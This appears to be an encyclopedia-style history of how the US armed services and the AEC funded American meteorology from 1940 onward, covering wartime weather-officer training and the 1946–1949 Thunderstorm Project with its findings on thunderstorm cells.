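# Cold War military patronage of meteorology and atmospheric science

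## American meteorology before 1945 and its new patrons

Between 1940 and the mid-1970s, the United States armed services and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that ran nuclear weapons development from 1947, paid for a large part of American research on the atmosphere. Their money went into the first computer weather forecasts, flights through thunderstorms, the tracking of radioactive fallout, attempts to weaken hurricanes, and much of the early work on weather satellites. Historians call this military patronage, a patron being a body that pays for research it does not carry out itself. The armed services and the AEC were also mission agencies, government bodies that fund research to serve their own task, such as defence, rather than science in general.

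### A field of forecasters

Before the war, most American meteorologists worked as forecasters and few did research. The historian Roger Turner, in *Weather Workers*, puts the number of trained forecasters in the country in 1940 at about 400. The largest employer was the Weather Bureau, the civilian forecasting service (since 1970 the National Weather Service), which belonged to the Department of Agriculture for most of the period. Its main product was a daily map of conditions at ground level. Forecasters used a storm's path and speed, and the behavior of similar past storms, to predict the weather a day or two ahead. This skill came from long experience of one region's weather. A Social Science Research Council description of the historian Kristine Harper's *Weather by the Numbers* calls the meteorology of these decades "more art than science".

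A more physical approach existed in Norway. Vilhelm Bjerknes had proposed in 1904 to treat forecasting as a problem in mechanics, and in 1917 and 1918 his group at Bergen worked out the ideas of the air mass (a large body of air with fairly uniform temperature and humidity) and the front (the sloping boundary where two air masses meet). The Weather Bureau did not adopt these methods until the late 1930s. Turner attributes the delay mostly to the difficulty of retraining staff and reorganising their work, and he notes that Congress rarely gave the Bureau enough new money for new duties. *Modernization and Innovation in the Weather Bureau*, a paper for the American Meteorological Society, defends the Bureau against historians who portray it as backward and, the paper argues, overlook its long record of improvement.

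Proper air-mass analysis requires upper-air observations, which are measurements of wind, temperature, pressure and humidity well above the ground, and the Bureau had very few. Until 1931 it relied mainly on instruments hung from kites, which rarely rose above 5,000 feet. It then began hiring private pilots, who earned $25 only if they got above 13,500 feet, with a bonus for each additional 1,000 feet. Twelve of them died in seven years. In 1938 the Bureau switched to the radiosonde, a balloon-borne instrument that radios its readings to the ground, but in 1940 it had only 34 radiosonde stations, each making one ascent a day.

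Only New York University, the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) awarded graduate degrees in the subject in 1937. European meteorologists, by contrast, had their own geophysical institutes.

Harper gives four reasons why American meteorology lagged. The subject was mostly descriptive and lacked rigour, so physicists and mathematicians looked down on it. It had little academic presence, and so few places to train people more rigorously. It had no steady patron, public or private. And the public regarded weather information as something the government should provide free and tailor to farmers, shippers, fruit growers and everyone else who asked. These problems reinforced one another. Universities had little reason to hire in a field without money or standing, and a public that thought anybody could guess the weather saw little reason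 to pay for research into it. The Bureau still took the blame when things went wrong. Harper (2006), in *Weather services as New Deal science policy hot spot*, describes how accusations that a poor forecast had caused the loss of the airship *Akron* in 1933, together with complaints from civil engineers, left President Roosevelt with a potential crisis in science policy.

Harper's point about patronage needs qualifying because aviation had already begun to fill the gap. In 1927 the Guggenheim Fund for the Promotion of Aeronautics, a private foundation, backed a model airline between Los Angeles and Oakland, and Carl-Gustaf Rossby, a Swedish student of Bjerknes, set up its weather service. Within about a year he had more than 35 stations along the route and on both sides of it reporting on a fixed schedule. The Fund stopped paying in early 1929, and the network nearly collapsed before the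 Bureau, which had at first refused, agreed to take over the stations. By 1940 the airlines employed about a quarter of the country's forecasters. In *Finding the Friendly Skies*, Turner (2008) calls air transport the most influential constituency that meteorology had after the First World War. Turner (2005) argues in *Aviation, World War II, and the reformation of American meteorological culture* that Rossby became a master at using the needs of aviation to win support for atmospheric physics. Meteorologists had therefore spent well over a decade seeking support for basic research from people who wanted safer flights before the military became a major patron.

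### The patrons and what they wanted

The war increased the number of forecasters more than tenfold and convinced the armed services to keep funding science. In *Air Force Geophysics* (1997), Ruth Liebowitz traces that funding. She was the historian of the Air Force laboratory she describes, so her account is better evidence of what the Air Force wanted than of how good the results were.

The Navy moved first, setting up the Office of Naval Research (ONR) in 1946 to fund research, much of it in universities. In geophysics, the Navy was most interested in oceanography and the ionosphere, the electrically charged upper air that reflects radio signals, because fleets depend on both. But ONR's interests were broad, and the February 1949 issue of its journal, *Research Reviews*, had articles on cosmic rays, radar and why fats go rancid.

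The Air Force became a separate service in September 1947 and at first had nothing comparable to ONR. It funded atmospheric research through the Geophysics Research Directorate (GRD), part of what became the Air Force Cambridge Research Laboratories, which worked next door to MIT until the mid-1950s. GRD grew out of a March 1947 directive that gave the Air Force's supply and engineering command responsibility for research in "meteorology and related geophysical fields". Unlike ONR, it was building its own laboratories while also paying professors elsewhere. Weather forecasting was its first priority, but in the late 1940s it spent most of its contract money on research into the air above about 100,000 feet, where missiles would fly. The services' work overlapped there, and in 1949 a Defense Department panel argued heatedly over which service should run upper-atmosphere research but failed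 to settle the matter. Scientists could also benefit from the overlap, as when ONR and GRD both paid for the computer forecasting project at Princeton.

The Atomic Energy Commission studied the atmosphere because it needed to know how far radioactive debris from nuclear explosions would travel, how long it would stay up and where it would come down. The debris could also serve as a tracer, a substance whose spread shows how air or water moves. According to the historian Ronald Doel's *Cold War and Earth Sciences* (2024), earth scientists of the early Cold War generally thought the debris's usefulness as a tracer outweighed the worries of geneticists and biological oceanographers about rising radioactivity.

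The other two patrons were civilian. The Weather Bureau wanted better daily forecasts for the public. It often joined military projects, but its budget for outside research was $90,000 in 1950, a tiny fraction of GRD's. Congress created the National Science Foundation (NSF) that same year to support basic research not tied to any military or other task. The NSF was late to fund meteorology on a large scale, and an NSF-funded national centre for atmospheric research opened only in 1960.

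### Why bombers needed meteorologists

The most valuable weapons of the early Cold War were long-range aircraft, submarines and guided missiles. Each had to travel through air or water whose behaviour nobody understood well. Doel argues that this is why officers with no particular interest in geophysics began to pay for it.

American bomber crews flying against Japan met unexpected winds near the top of the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere, which holds nearly all the weather and reaches up to roughly 12 kilometres (7 miles). Meteorologists now call these narrow, fast currents jet streams. When the Norwegian-born meteorologist Sverre Petterssen left MIT for the Air Force in the late 1940s, TIME magazine explained that a strategic air fleet would have to know the weather 5,000 miles and 20 hours ahead. Those figures imply an average speed of 250 miles an hour, so an unforeseen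 headwind of 50 miles an hour along the whole route would add five hours to the flight, and the crew might run out of fuel. The Air Force was then charting conditions up to 20,000 feet over the whole northern hemisphere and planned to go up to 40,000.

Forecasting winds over such distances requires some knowledge of the general circulation, the average worldwide pattern of winds and of the heat and moisture they carry, because watching one storm at a time is not enough. GRD therefore paid for research with no obvious connection to bombing. *Air Force Geophysical Research* (1953), by staff members of three GRD laboratories, describes experiments with a fluid in a rotating cylinder heated at the rim, a crude model of an atmosphere that is warm at the equator and cold at the pole. At 4.81 turns a minute the fluid broke into waves and closed eddies much like those of the middle latitudes, while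 at 2.92 turns it settled into a smooth, nearly symmetrical vortex. The same laboratories floated balloons between 50,000 and 100,000 feet to study how the air moved there.

The Arctic mattered because it lies between North America and the Soviet Union and had hardly any weather stations. The Air Force also needed places to land there before in-flight refuelling became routine. Through the 1950s GRD studied ice islands, which are thick slabs of drifting ice, and its second chief, Major Joseph Fletcher, manned a station on one, T-3, near the North Pole. Elsewhere on the pack ice, scientists landed by aircraft, set off TNT charges and timed the echoes to measure the thickness of the ice and the depth of the sea. Follow-up work showed how to make landing strips on the islands in case of war. Some of the research was dual-use from the start. Storms at sea seem to cause faint vibrations in the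 Earth's crust, and GRD's staff hoped to use these to track weather in places observers could not reach.

Another goal was an all-weather air force that could fly and fight through cloud, ice and storms. Jets flew higher than earlier aircraft and met turbulence that few people had studied. Aerial refuelling, once introduced, required two aircraft to meet in clear and fairly calm air while one of them carried nuclear weapons. GRD therefore studied visibility at every altitude that military aircraft used, the growth of droplets into rain, and the seeding of clouds with dry ice or silver iodide.

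The Committee on Geophysical Sciences, one of 16 technical committees under the Defense Department's Research and Development Board, had to persuade the department to fund this research. In 1948 the committee's deputy executive director, the climatologist Helmut Landsberg, wrote a long pamphlet, *Geophysics and Warfare*, explaining why the services should sponsor it. He described how the environment had affected recent wars, then explained what each of the geophysical sciences, from geology and hydrology to terrestrial magnetism, could add to military strength. Liebowitz could not find the 1948 text, only an unclassified version from 1954, so the two cannot be compared.

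In the same year the committee surveyed the country's geophysical researchers. It concluded that there were too few for military and civilian needs and recommended money for universities to train more. Its panels on meteorology and oceanography agreed. Geophysicists had an interest in reporting such a shortage, but other evidence points the same way. According to the institutional history of NSF NCAR, the national centre that opened in 1960, about 90 percent of American meteorologists in mid-century worked for the federal government, mainly as forecasters, and meteorology had the smallest share of doctorates of any science. The war had produced thousands of forecasters but far fewer people able to work on theory.

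### How a research contract worked

Most of the money reached universities through research contracts. Typically a professor sent an agency a proposal that set out the problem, method, staff and cost, often after discussing it with the agency's scientific officers. If the officers liked it, the university signed a contract for a fixed period and sum, which covered salaries, graduate students and equipment. The group reported its progress at intervals, wrote up its results at the end, and could then ask for a renewal. A contract could be as loose as an agreement to study a broad subject or as specific as an order for a particular instrument.

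Patrons could offer equipment as well as money. The Navy lent B-29 bombers to cosmic-ray physicists at the University of Chicago, who flew them for six to eight hours at a time from Peru, Panama and places further north. The physicists chose the research question themselves, but a civilian patron could not easily have supplied the aircraft.

University scientists also advised the military agencies that funded research. ONR had a civilian advisory board, and the Air Force's Scientific Advisory Board had a Geophysics Panel, led by Joseph Kaplan of the University of California at Los Angeles (UCLA), which reviewed and in effect tutored the young GRD. UCLA was also one of GRD's contractors. These overlapping roles make it hard to separate patrons who decided from scientists who obeyed.

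A secrecy stamp from these years is, on its own, weak evidence that a patron wanted to hide a result. ONR marked its journal "Restricted" throughout its first year, 1948, although no article contained classified matter. The editors wanted to stop people from reprinting their authors' work without permission. They dropped the marking in January 1949 after finding that it caused more trouble than it was worth, and the authors they asked did not object. GRD began an open series of research papers in 1949 and a second series, for more applied work, in 1952, and it classified a fair number of the papers in the second.

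### What would count as steering

Steering here means that a patron changed which questions scientists asked, which methods they used or what they published, compared with what they would otherwise have done. That comparison is hard to make. Paul Forman, a historian of physics, asked what kind of science resulted from military sponsorship. Daniel Kevles answered, in Doel's summary, that research has no normative path from which a patron could divert it.

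One can accept Kevles's point and still compare what scientists did with military money to what they had meant to do before it came, as shown in their proposals, letters and earlier papers. The Air Force supported a professor if it paid him to work faster on the high-altitude winds he was already studying, and steered him if he took up Arctic ice because it would pay for nothing else. Cases in which nobody changes his mind are harder to judge, because a patron can leave every scientist free and still reshape a field by deciding which of them can afford students. Doel, quoted in the magazine Distillations, writes that military needs raised the fortunes of some environmental sciences and "decreased opportunities in others".

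Turner concludes in *Weathering Heights* that aviation had centred meteorology on the needs of pilots, at the expense of fields such as agricultural climatology. Much of that shift came before the Cold War, so the earlier field was not a neutral baseline either. Without the Air Force, American meteorologists might well have gone on studying the upper air for the airlines, with less money and fewer aircraft. Judging a military patron's influence on any project therefore requires knowing what its scientists had planned to do before the patron appeared, and whether they then did something else.

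## Training weather officers for the war, 1940 to 1945

In July 1940 the United States had about 377 qualified weather forecasters. The Weather Bureau employed 150 of them, the airlines 94, the Army 62 and the Navy 46, and the other 25 worked in universities and elsewhere. The Army, the Navy and the Bureau estimated that together they needed at least 280 more. *Weather Training in the AAF, 1937-1945* (Walters, 1952), an official Air Force study, attributes the Army's shortage partly to its own practices. The Air Corps, the Army's air arm, had sent no more than eight officers a year to study meteorology, and it expected them to be pilots, preferably with four years' service.

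The Air Corps weather staff now proposed to enlist 30 recent college graduates who would never fly. General Henry Arnold, the head of the Corps, asked for 40. When he saw the national count, he wrote that he was "not satisfied" with that either, and the target became 150. Twenty men who had failed flying training took a ten-and-a-half-week summer course at MIT so they could teach weather to pilots. The rest would take a nine-month graduate course at one of five universities.

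Carl-Gustaf Rossby did much to make the five university programmes possible. He had built up MIT's graduate programme from 1928, and in 1940 he was starting an Institute of Meteorology at the University of Chicago. Universities had lost money on the subject. White (2006), in *Tuskegee (Weather) Airmen*, cites a letter in which Rossby estimated that MIT had spent about $200,000 on meteorology between 1928 and 1938 and probably earned no more than $25,000 in tuition. The war then brought students by the hundreds. Chicago taught its first meteorology course in autumn 1940, and cadets attended. Sverre Petterssen ran the course at MIT, Irving Krick at Caltech, Gardner Emmons at New York University, and Jakob Bjerknes, the son of Vilhelm, at UCLA. Three of the five directors, Rossby, Petterssen and Bjerknes, were Scandinavian.

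### What the cadets studied

An applicant in 1940 needed an engineering degree, or another degree with two years of mathematics, including calculus, and a year of physics. He could be no older than 26 when commissioned. The typical Weather Bureau forecaster had not had to meet these requirements.

The universities all taught versions of the course that MIT had developed over about 15 years. At Chicago, cadets studied dynamic meteorology, which applies the laws of motion and heat to the air, in all three terms. They also took synoptic meteorology, the analysis of weather maps drawn from simultaneous observations in many places, and later the physics of the high atmosphere. Laboratory work took more hours than any lecture course. Visiting lecturers also covered physical oceanography, which few airfield officers would have needed.

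In late 1942 the Army wanted to cut the course to seven months. Rossby resisted, and they settled on 33 weeks in three terms. Cadets spent six hours a day in class and four in supervised study, six days a week. They had about two hours of laboratory and field work for every hour of lectures, and an examination every week.

Early in 1943 an Army weather chief collected complaints from the men who had to use the graduates. They said that few of the new officers could analyse winds at high altitude or in the tropics, and that the officers could not explain a forecast aloud to a pilot and did not know how to fill in the forms. The universities replied that they lacked the equipment and experienced staff to teach station work. The Army had already decided to put a model weather station in each university. It installed the stations in the summer and autumn of 1943, and cadets took turns there as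 observers and forecasters. The universities also asked for a fourth term of practical work, but headquarters refused because it had ruled that no technical course could get longer.

A test in the spring of 1944 gives some idea of how well the course worked. Students and instructors at six schools made the same short-range forecasts as working Army forecasters, predicting pressure, temperature, cloud ceiling, visibility and rain or snow. Three of the schools beat the average field station. The Army's own school at Chanute Field in Illinois, which used the same curriculum and took its teachers from the universities and the Weather Bureau, did best. The comparison is rough, because MIT and New York University did not have enough forms to test everybody, but it suggests that the course could be taught well without its famous professors.

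### Who controlled the course

In October 1942 General H. M. McClelland, who oversaw the weather service, proposed a University Meteorological Committee to tie the five universities more closely to the Army. Rossby chaired its executive subcommittee from Chicago. Its staff screened more than 30,000 applications that winter and accepted about 10,000, and it also took on the curriculum. The generals of the Army's Technical Training Command disliked having civilians in Chicago direct an Army course, and in February 1943 they got the committee reduced to an advisory body.

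That April Rossby wrote to an adviser of the Secretary of War, complaining that the country's leading meteorologists were being used only for basic training while people with "at the most eight months of basic course in meteorology" made policy. He also wanted each university to specialise in the weather of particular regions, but in October 1943 Army weather officers overruled him and decided that cadets should learn principles that applied everywhere.

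The Army fixed the length of the course, imposed drill and uniforms, and had the final say on regional studies. The core of mathematics and physics came from the universities, which had taught it before the Army became a large customer. Rossby kept most of his syllabus, though he lost much of his formal authority. Some of the generals disliked how much academic work the programme involved, but Arnold's planners had no other source of trained forecasters.

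### Ten thousand officers

Training classes grew as the Army raised its estimate of how many weather officers it needed. In February 1942 it had about 330 and thought it needed 1,000. By that autumn the estimate was 4,000, and after McClelland visited Britain the Army expected to need 10,000 by early 1945.

| Start | Cadets | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 1940 | 116 | Five universities |
| July 1941 | 182 | Five universities |
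| March 1942 | 440 | Five universities |
| September 1942 | 400 | Three universities |
| November 1942 | about 1,750 | Five universities |
| January 1943 | 586 | Army school, Grand Rapids, Michigan |
| March 1943 | 887 | Army school, Grand Rapids |
| June 1943 | 500 | Three universities |
| October 1943 | about 1,400 | Five universities |
| October 1943 | 467 | Army school, Chanute Field |

The date of the largest class is uncertain. White puts it in November 1942. Walters reports that the universities agreed to that date but also says that about 1,750 cadets started on 4 January 1943. Both dates probably refer to the same class. The classes in the table add up to about 6,700 cadets, which is consistent with the roughly 6,200 who finished. A second class of 1,750 would bring the total to nearly 8,500.

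Men who knew calculus were scarce, and industry and the other services wanted them too. The Army raised the age limit to 30 and, from October 1942, accepted two years of college instead of three. It also paid for preparatory courses at about 20 colleges and universities. A six-month course was for men with some college mathematics, and a year-long course taught high-school graduates calculus, vector analysis and mechanics. In the spring of 1943 these courses had about 5,100 students.

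That May the Army discovered that it had far too many weather officers. Headquarters removed them from nearly every combat squadron, and Major General Barney Giles argued that the 4,500 due by December would be enough through 1944. Jonas Jonasson's *The AAF Weather Service*, a chapter of the official wartime history, calls the earlier figure a "gross overestimate". It attributes the error to staff officers new to the subject, the mistaken belief that every squadron needed its own forecaster, and competition for able recruits. That competition gave the service good reason to guess high. One weather officer defended the programme by saying that wars were lost through shortages, not overages.

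The October 1943 classes were the last, apart from 32 men who later got a second chance. They graduated in June 1944, and most never did weather duty. Of the program's 6,200 graduates, more than 1,800 went to other work. The preparatory students fared worse. Army boards interviewed 6,119 of them and assigned most of those still in preparatory training to train instead as aircrew, communications officers, weather observers, radar specialists or mechanics. At Denison University in Ohio, someone wrote the date of the board's visit on a blackboard with the date of Pearl Harbor.

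The Army also trained enlisted men, and at one point estimated that it would need 20,000. Observers read the instruments and plotted the maps, and a smaller number learned to forecast at Chanute in about six months. They needed only high-school mathematics and physics. The forecasting course usually passed 40 to 50 percent of its students until early 1943, when the school was ordered to pass 85 percent. By the spring of 1945 the weather service ran about 900 stations, more than 600 of them abroad.

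### Women and Black cadets

About 100 of the roughly 6,000 military officers who trained in meteorology during the war were women, according to University of Chicago Magazine's *A change of climate*. Civilian women also taught. Joanne Simpson, then Joanne Gerould, was an astrophysics student who had to take meteorology for her pilot's licence. Ten minutes after she went to see Rossby, she was a trainee teacher in the cadet programme. Six other women joined with her. After the war, faculty told her that a doctorate was unsuitable for women because meteorologists worked at night and flew in aircraft. When she chose to study clouds, Rossby said the subject would suit "a little girl" because so few people were interested in it. In 1949 she became the first woman to earn a doctorate in meteorology.

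The Army segregated its units by race, but it could not easily set up separate meteorology departments, so Black cadets sat in the same classes as white cadets at every school except Caltech, which had no Black cadets. The first, Wallace Reed, had a mathematics degree from the University of New Hampshire. He finished at MIT in February 1942 and took charge of the weather station at Tuskegee, Alabama, where the Army trained its Black pilots. Other Black weather officers went to the segregated fighter and bomber groups. In Italy one of them, Milton Hopkins, helped out at the main base weather station until a visiting general objected to his presence.

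The Army set its requirement for Black weather officers at seven and eventually trained 14 through the cadet programme, about 0.2 percent of the total. Judge William Hastie, the War Department's civilian aide on Black affairs, heard from many qualified applicants who could not get in. He resigned in January 1943 because the air forces confined Black servicemen to a few segregated units. At the time, the air forces were lowering their entry standards because they could not find enough men who knew calculus.

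### Where the graduates went

By White's figures, fewer than 20 percent of the weather officers stayed in the service after the war. Twenty percent of 6,200 is 1,240, more than three times the number of forecasters in the whole country in 1940. Even half that number would have given the Air Force alone more trained people than the entire profession had five years earlier.

Others went to the airlines, the Weather Bureau and the universities, and many left meteorology altogether. White's account of the Tuskegee weather officers shows the range of outcomes, though the group was tiny. Five of the original 15 served until retirement, an unusually high share, and most of those five ran weather detachments or worked on high-altitude research and new instruments. Reed became a meteorologist for Pan American Airways in the Philippines and then worked for the Weather Bureau there. Two became doctors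 and one a dentist. Two died in aircraft accidents, one of them during the war.

Charles Anderson, who had a chemistry degree from Lincoln University in Missouri, became a weather cadet at the University of Chicago after poor eyesight kept him from flying. From 1948 he worked as a civilian in cloud physics at the Air Force's Cambridge laboratories, where his research included looking for ways to get rid of the condensation trails behind high-flying aircraft. In 1960, at MIT, he became the first African American to earn a doctorate in meteorology. He later taught at the University of Wisconsin.

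Forecasters moved into research through graduate school, much of it publicly funded. The GI Bill of 1944 paid veterans' tuition, and the Air Force sent some serving officers back to university. Others stayed where they had trained, including Edward Lorenz, who had come to MIT's wartime course from mathematics at Harvard and became one of the leading theorists of the atmosphere.

### Did the war make the field?

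Turner thinks the training programme was Rossby's most important achievement. It taught 6,200 people to see weather in the physical and quantitative terms of the Bergen school, Vilhelm Bjerknes's group in Norway. Turner says they "swamped" postwar meteorology and dominated its university, military and commercial organisations for decades.

The First World War offers a rough way to separate the effect of the number of men trained from the effect of what they were taught. In 1918 the Army ran a weather school in Texas that trained about 550 men, a large number for so small a field. Most were graduates in engineering or science or former Weather Bureau observers. But the course lasted two months and taught them to take and report observations, not to explain the weather. The school closed after the armistice, and by 1937 the Army's weather service had shrunk to 180 enlisted men and a handful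 of officers. Training many men had not been enough to produce a lasting effect. The comparison is imperfect because the men of 1918 came home to a country with hardly any airlines and no military patron willing to fund atmospheric research. The men trained in the Second World War had both an airline industry and military funding, so the curriculum cannot explain all of what happened after 1945.

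MIT had already been teaching the wartime curriculum for more than a decade, and airlines were hiring people who understood air masses in the 1930s. Houghton (1996), in *Meteorology Education in the United States after 1945*, credits the growing acceptance of meteorology as a science to better theory, observations in three dimensions, and wartime training. Wartime training put thousands of students through a course that had previously reached a few dozen, before the older, more empirical way of forecasting had produced a comparable generation of forecasters.

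The five universities had rival ideas of what meteorology should be. Krick, at Caltech, promised long-range forecasts and had powerful friends in the Army Air Forces. Turner argues that the Bergen school's followers set out to isolate and discredit Krick, and that their success shaped scientists' attitudes to long-range forecasting and weather modification for years. The thousands of graduates who shared their training presumably helped them.

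The shortage that officials complained of after the war, as in the 1948 survey of geophysicists, was largely of people who could do research, while the 1,800 surplus weather officers were men who could run an airfield weather station. Rossby had written in 1943 that eight months of study did not make a professional meteorologist. Forecasters could run short as well. When the Korean War began in 1950, the Air Force needed Hopkins and another Tuskegee weather officer, Archie Williams, as forecasters, so it cancelled the research and engineering posts it had planned for them, even though Williams had just finished two years of graduate engineering.

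## The Thunderstorm Project, 1946 to 1949

The war left the Army with spare aircraft, radar sets, pilots and forecasters. In the summers of 1946 and 1947 the Weather Bureau used some of them to study how air moves inside a thunderstorm, which nobody had been able to work out from the ground. Military crews flew repeatedly through storms over Florida and Ohio while instruments below them recorded wind, pressure and rain.

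### Who wanted the study

On 31 August 1940 an airliner flew into a storm over Lovettsville, Virginia, and crashed, killing everyone on board, including Senator Ernest Lundeen of Minnesota. The following March a House committee began a two-year investigation of air accidents. Smithsonian Magazine's *When a Team of Meteorologists and Combat Pilots Set Out to Understand* recounts that the committee's evidence pointed repeatedly to thunderstorms. The Civil Aeronautics Administration later attributed 56 accidents between 1938 and 1945 to them. That count covers only commercial and private aircraft, in years when the war had sharply reduced civil flying. Doswell (2007) writes in *Historical Overview of Severe Convective Storms Research* that wartime flying had shown the military how little science lay behind its thunderstorm forecasts.

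By 2 August 1945, before Japan surrendered, Weather Bureau chief Francis Reichelderfer had named Horace Byers to direct a study. Byers had been Rossby's assistant on the Guggenheim airline weather service in 1928 and later ran much of the cadet programme at Chicago.

The National Weather Service says Congress "mandated and funded" the project in 1945. The legislative record suggests a slower process. The House Interstate and Foreign Commerce Committee held hearings on a thunderstorm bill on 19 and 20 February 1946, published as *Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938 (Meteorology and Thunderstorms)* (1946), and Bulwinkle submitted the committee's report on the bill, *Thunderstorms* (1946), that April. Braham and Malone, in *Horace Robert Byers*, a memoir of the project's director, date the law to 1946 and write that Congress passed it under pressure from the airlines, the military departments and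 the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), the government's aeronautical research agency. But a note in the U.S. Code dates the act that directed the Bureau to study the internal structure of thunderstorms to 16 June 1948, after both flying seasons were over. The agencies evidently started work before the act directed it, perhaps with money Congress had voted earlier through ordinary appropriations.

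### Was it military-funded?

The U.S. Weather Bureau's *A Report on Thunderstorm Conditions Affecting Flight Operations* (1948), by Byers's team, describes how the agencies divided the work. The Bureau planned and directed the project and was responsible for the analysis. The Air Force provided most of the observing resources, including the aircraft, crews, radars and bases. NACA supplied the instruments that measured turbulence and supervised their use. The Navy contributed ground equipment, electrical measurements and some money. Staff at the University of Chicago helped with the analysis.

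The Thunderstorm Project is better described as military-equipped and civilian-run than as military-funded, which could wrongly suggest that the Air Force commissioned the research and received the results. The armed services' support was still indispensable, and the War Department gave the project a priority second only to the atomic bomb tests at Bikini.

The aircraft were P-61C Black Widows, twin-engined night fighters that the Air Force no longer needed in that role. Their nose radar, built to find enemy bombers in the dark, also detected storms. Lending the planes cost the Air Force far less than buying new aircraft would have cost the Weather Bureau, which had very little money for outside research. Radar expertise was also scarce outside the military. During the war, the authorities had made Byers remove a mention of weather radar from his textbook for security reasons.

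The Air Force also stood to gain, and the pilots in Ohio belonged to its All-Weather Flying Division.

Byers had studied thunderstorms before the project, and the loan of aircraft did not change his subject. He had used a soil conservation agency's network of rain gauges in Ohio to study thunderstorm rainfall. His patrons wanted safer flights, and the project's advisers decided that the first step was to work out the physical structure of a storm. The patrons had more influence on how the team presented its results. The analysts sorted most of their measurements by altitude, because altitude was one of the few things a pilot in a storm could choose.

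### Flying through the storms

The project spent the 1946 season near Orlando because Florida has more thunderstorms than any other part of the country. In 1947 it moved to Wilmington, Ohio, where storms also form along cold fronts and in squall lines (long rows of storms that advance together). Both places had military airfields, which Roscoe Braham, the senior analyst, later gave as one of the two reasons for choosing them.

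Five aircraft flew through each storm at roughly the same time, one above another at intervals of 5,000 feet. In Ohio the lowest flew at 5,000 feet and the highest at 25,000. In Florida each flew 1,000 feet higher. A controller at a ground radar directed the aircraft, and cameras photographed the radar screens so that analysts could match each measurement to a place in the storm. Automatic weather stations, 55 in Florida and 62 in Ohio, recorded the surface weather. The Ohio stations stood about two miles apart. Six stations there also sent up radiosondes, and five more tracked balloons by radar to measure the wind.

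To measure a vertical current, a pilot set his aircraft for straight and level flight at slow cruising speed, then touched the controls as little as possible. If the aircraft rose 1,000 feet in 40 seconds without his help, the air was rising at about 25 feet a second. Instruments recorded every movement of the controls, and the analysts threw out the stretches in which the pilot had intervened. But pilots intervened when they thought the aircraft was in danger, so the figures probably leave out some of the roughest moments.

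Braham recalled the rule that "no storm was to be avoided because it appeared too large or too violent". According to Smithsonian Magazine, one August afternoon in 1947 a gust stood Lieutenant Tom Mahon's aircraft on its tail at 20,000 feet and stalled it. Lieutenant Joe Hargett, flying 5,000 feet below, rose 5,000 feet in less than a minute. Nobody died on the project, although lightning struck its aircraft 21 times and hail dented them.

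*Storm chasers*, an AOPA article for private pilots that draws on the project's final report, gives the totals as 76 thunderstorms and 1,362 penetrations. The U.S. Weather Bureau had counted 76 missions and 1,363 traverses the year before, and its tables list 551 traverses in Florida and 812 in Ohio, which add up to 1,363. The 76 is probably the number of missions rather than storms, since the analysts separately selected 179 storms that had passed over the ground stations. The crews spent about 70 hours inside cloud, or roughly three minutes a traverse.

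### The life of a cell

Braham, a graduate student and former bomber pilot, found from the data that a thunderstorm consists of one or more cells, each with its own vertical currents, and that every cell passes through the same three stages.

In the cumulus stage, the cell contains only rising air. As this warm, moist air rises, it cools and its water vapour condenses into droplets. Condensation releases heat, which keeps the air warmer and lighter than its surroundings, so it continues to rise. The balloon measurements showed that most of the air enters through the sides of the cloud rather than its base. This outside air is cooler and drier, and as it mixes in, the updraught loses much of its extra warmth.

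The mature stage begins when rain starts to fall through the cloud. The drops drag air down with them, and some of them evaporate, which cools the air further. Mixing has already left the updraught only slightly warmer than its surroundings, so the drag and cooling easily turn part of it into a downdraught. The cell is most violent while strong rising and sinking currents exist side by side.

By the last stage, the downdraught has spread through the whole lower part of the cell. This cuts off the cloud's supply of warm air, so the rain dies out. The team called this the anvil stage in 1948, and meteorologists now call it the dissipating stage. A cell starts to weaken after about half an hour. The storm as a whole can last much longer, because the cold air spreads along the ground and lifts the warm air ahead of it, which can start new cells.

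Meteorologists had known little about downdraughts before the project. The strongest updraught in the final report moved at 58 miles an hour and the strongest downdraught at 38, but most were much gentler. In Florida, updraughts averaged about 12 miles an hour at 6,000 feet and 16 or 17 at the higher levels, while downdraughts averaged between 12 and 15. A single strong updraught at high altitude could still lift an aircraft flying at 150 miles an hour by as much as 6,000 feet. A downdraught could lower an aircraft at 6,000 feet by less than 1,400 feet, so it was unlikely to drive the aircraft into the ground on its own.

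The bumps came from gusts, which are between 30 and 300 feet across, much smaller than draughts. In Florida the worst were near the freezing level, at about 16,000 feet.

Older flying manuals had advised pilots to look for smooth air in heavy rain. But in the Ohio data, crews reported heavy turbulence in about a quarter of their observations in heavy rain and only 4 percent of those in light rain. Radar detects rain but cannot detect turbulence directly, so if the two usually occur together, a pilot can use radar to see which part of a storm to avoid.

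### What the flights missed

In 1948 the team concluded that "all thunderstorms are fundamentally similar", but its sample was too narrow to support this. Doswell points out that most of the storms were not severe, because the flights took place in summer. Severe storms are more common on the Great Plains in spring, and the team acknowledged that it had worked far from the region where the most hail reaches the ground.

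The most important omission was the supercell, which radar meteorologists, some of them working for the Air Force, described in the 1960s. It has a single rotating updraught that can last for hours, and it produces most of the strongest tornadoes. It forms where the wind changes greatly with height. The wind tilts the storm and carries the rain away from the updraught, so the rain does not shut it down as it does in an ordinary cell. The three-stage model still describes ordinary cells well, but a forecaster relying on it would have no reason to expect a storm that lasts for hours.

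In March 1948, about two weeks before Byers signed the preface to the preliminary report, a tornado wrecked aircraft at Tinker Air Force Base in Oklahoma. The Air Force at once ordered two of its officers, Ernest Fawbush and Robert Miller, to find a way of forecasting tornadoes. They needed to know which days would produce severe storms, and average draught speeds were of little use for that.

The aircraft also flew too low to sample the tops. Radar in Ohio showed that the tops of 185 storms averaged about 37,000 feet, with the highest at 56,000, so the upper third of a typical storm lay above the highest aircraft. The team did not observe a downburst either, an unusually violent downdraft that spreads out when it hits the ground. In 1977 Byers and the severe-storm researcher Tetsuya Fujita, whom he had brought to Chicago from Japan, published an analysis that attributed an airliner crash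 at New York's Kennedy airport two years earlier to a downburst.

### Pilots and later field campaigns

The Bureau published the preliminary report in April 1948, priced at 15 cents, with the analysis only half finished, so that pilots could use it that summer. Much of it dealt with take-off and landing. When the cold air from a downdraught reaches an airfield, the wind can jump from 4 or 5 miles an hour to 18 within seconds, and one Ohio storm produced a gust of 62. The gusty weather lasted 17 minutes on average. In their final report, *The Thunderstorm* (1949), Byers and Braham concluded that delaying a take-off by even five minutes would make strong turbulence less likely, and recommended radar as one of the best instruments for flying near storms.

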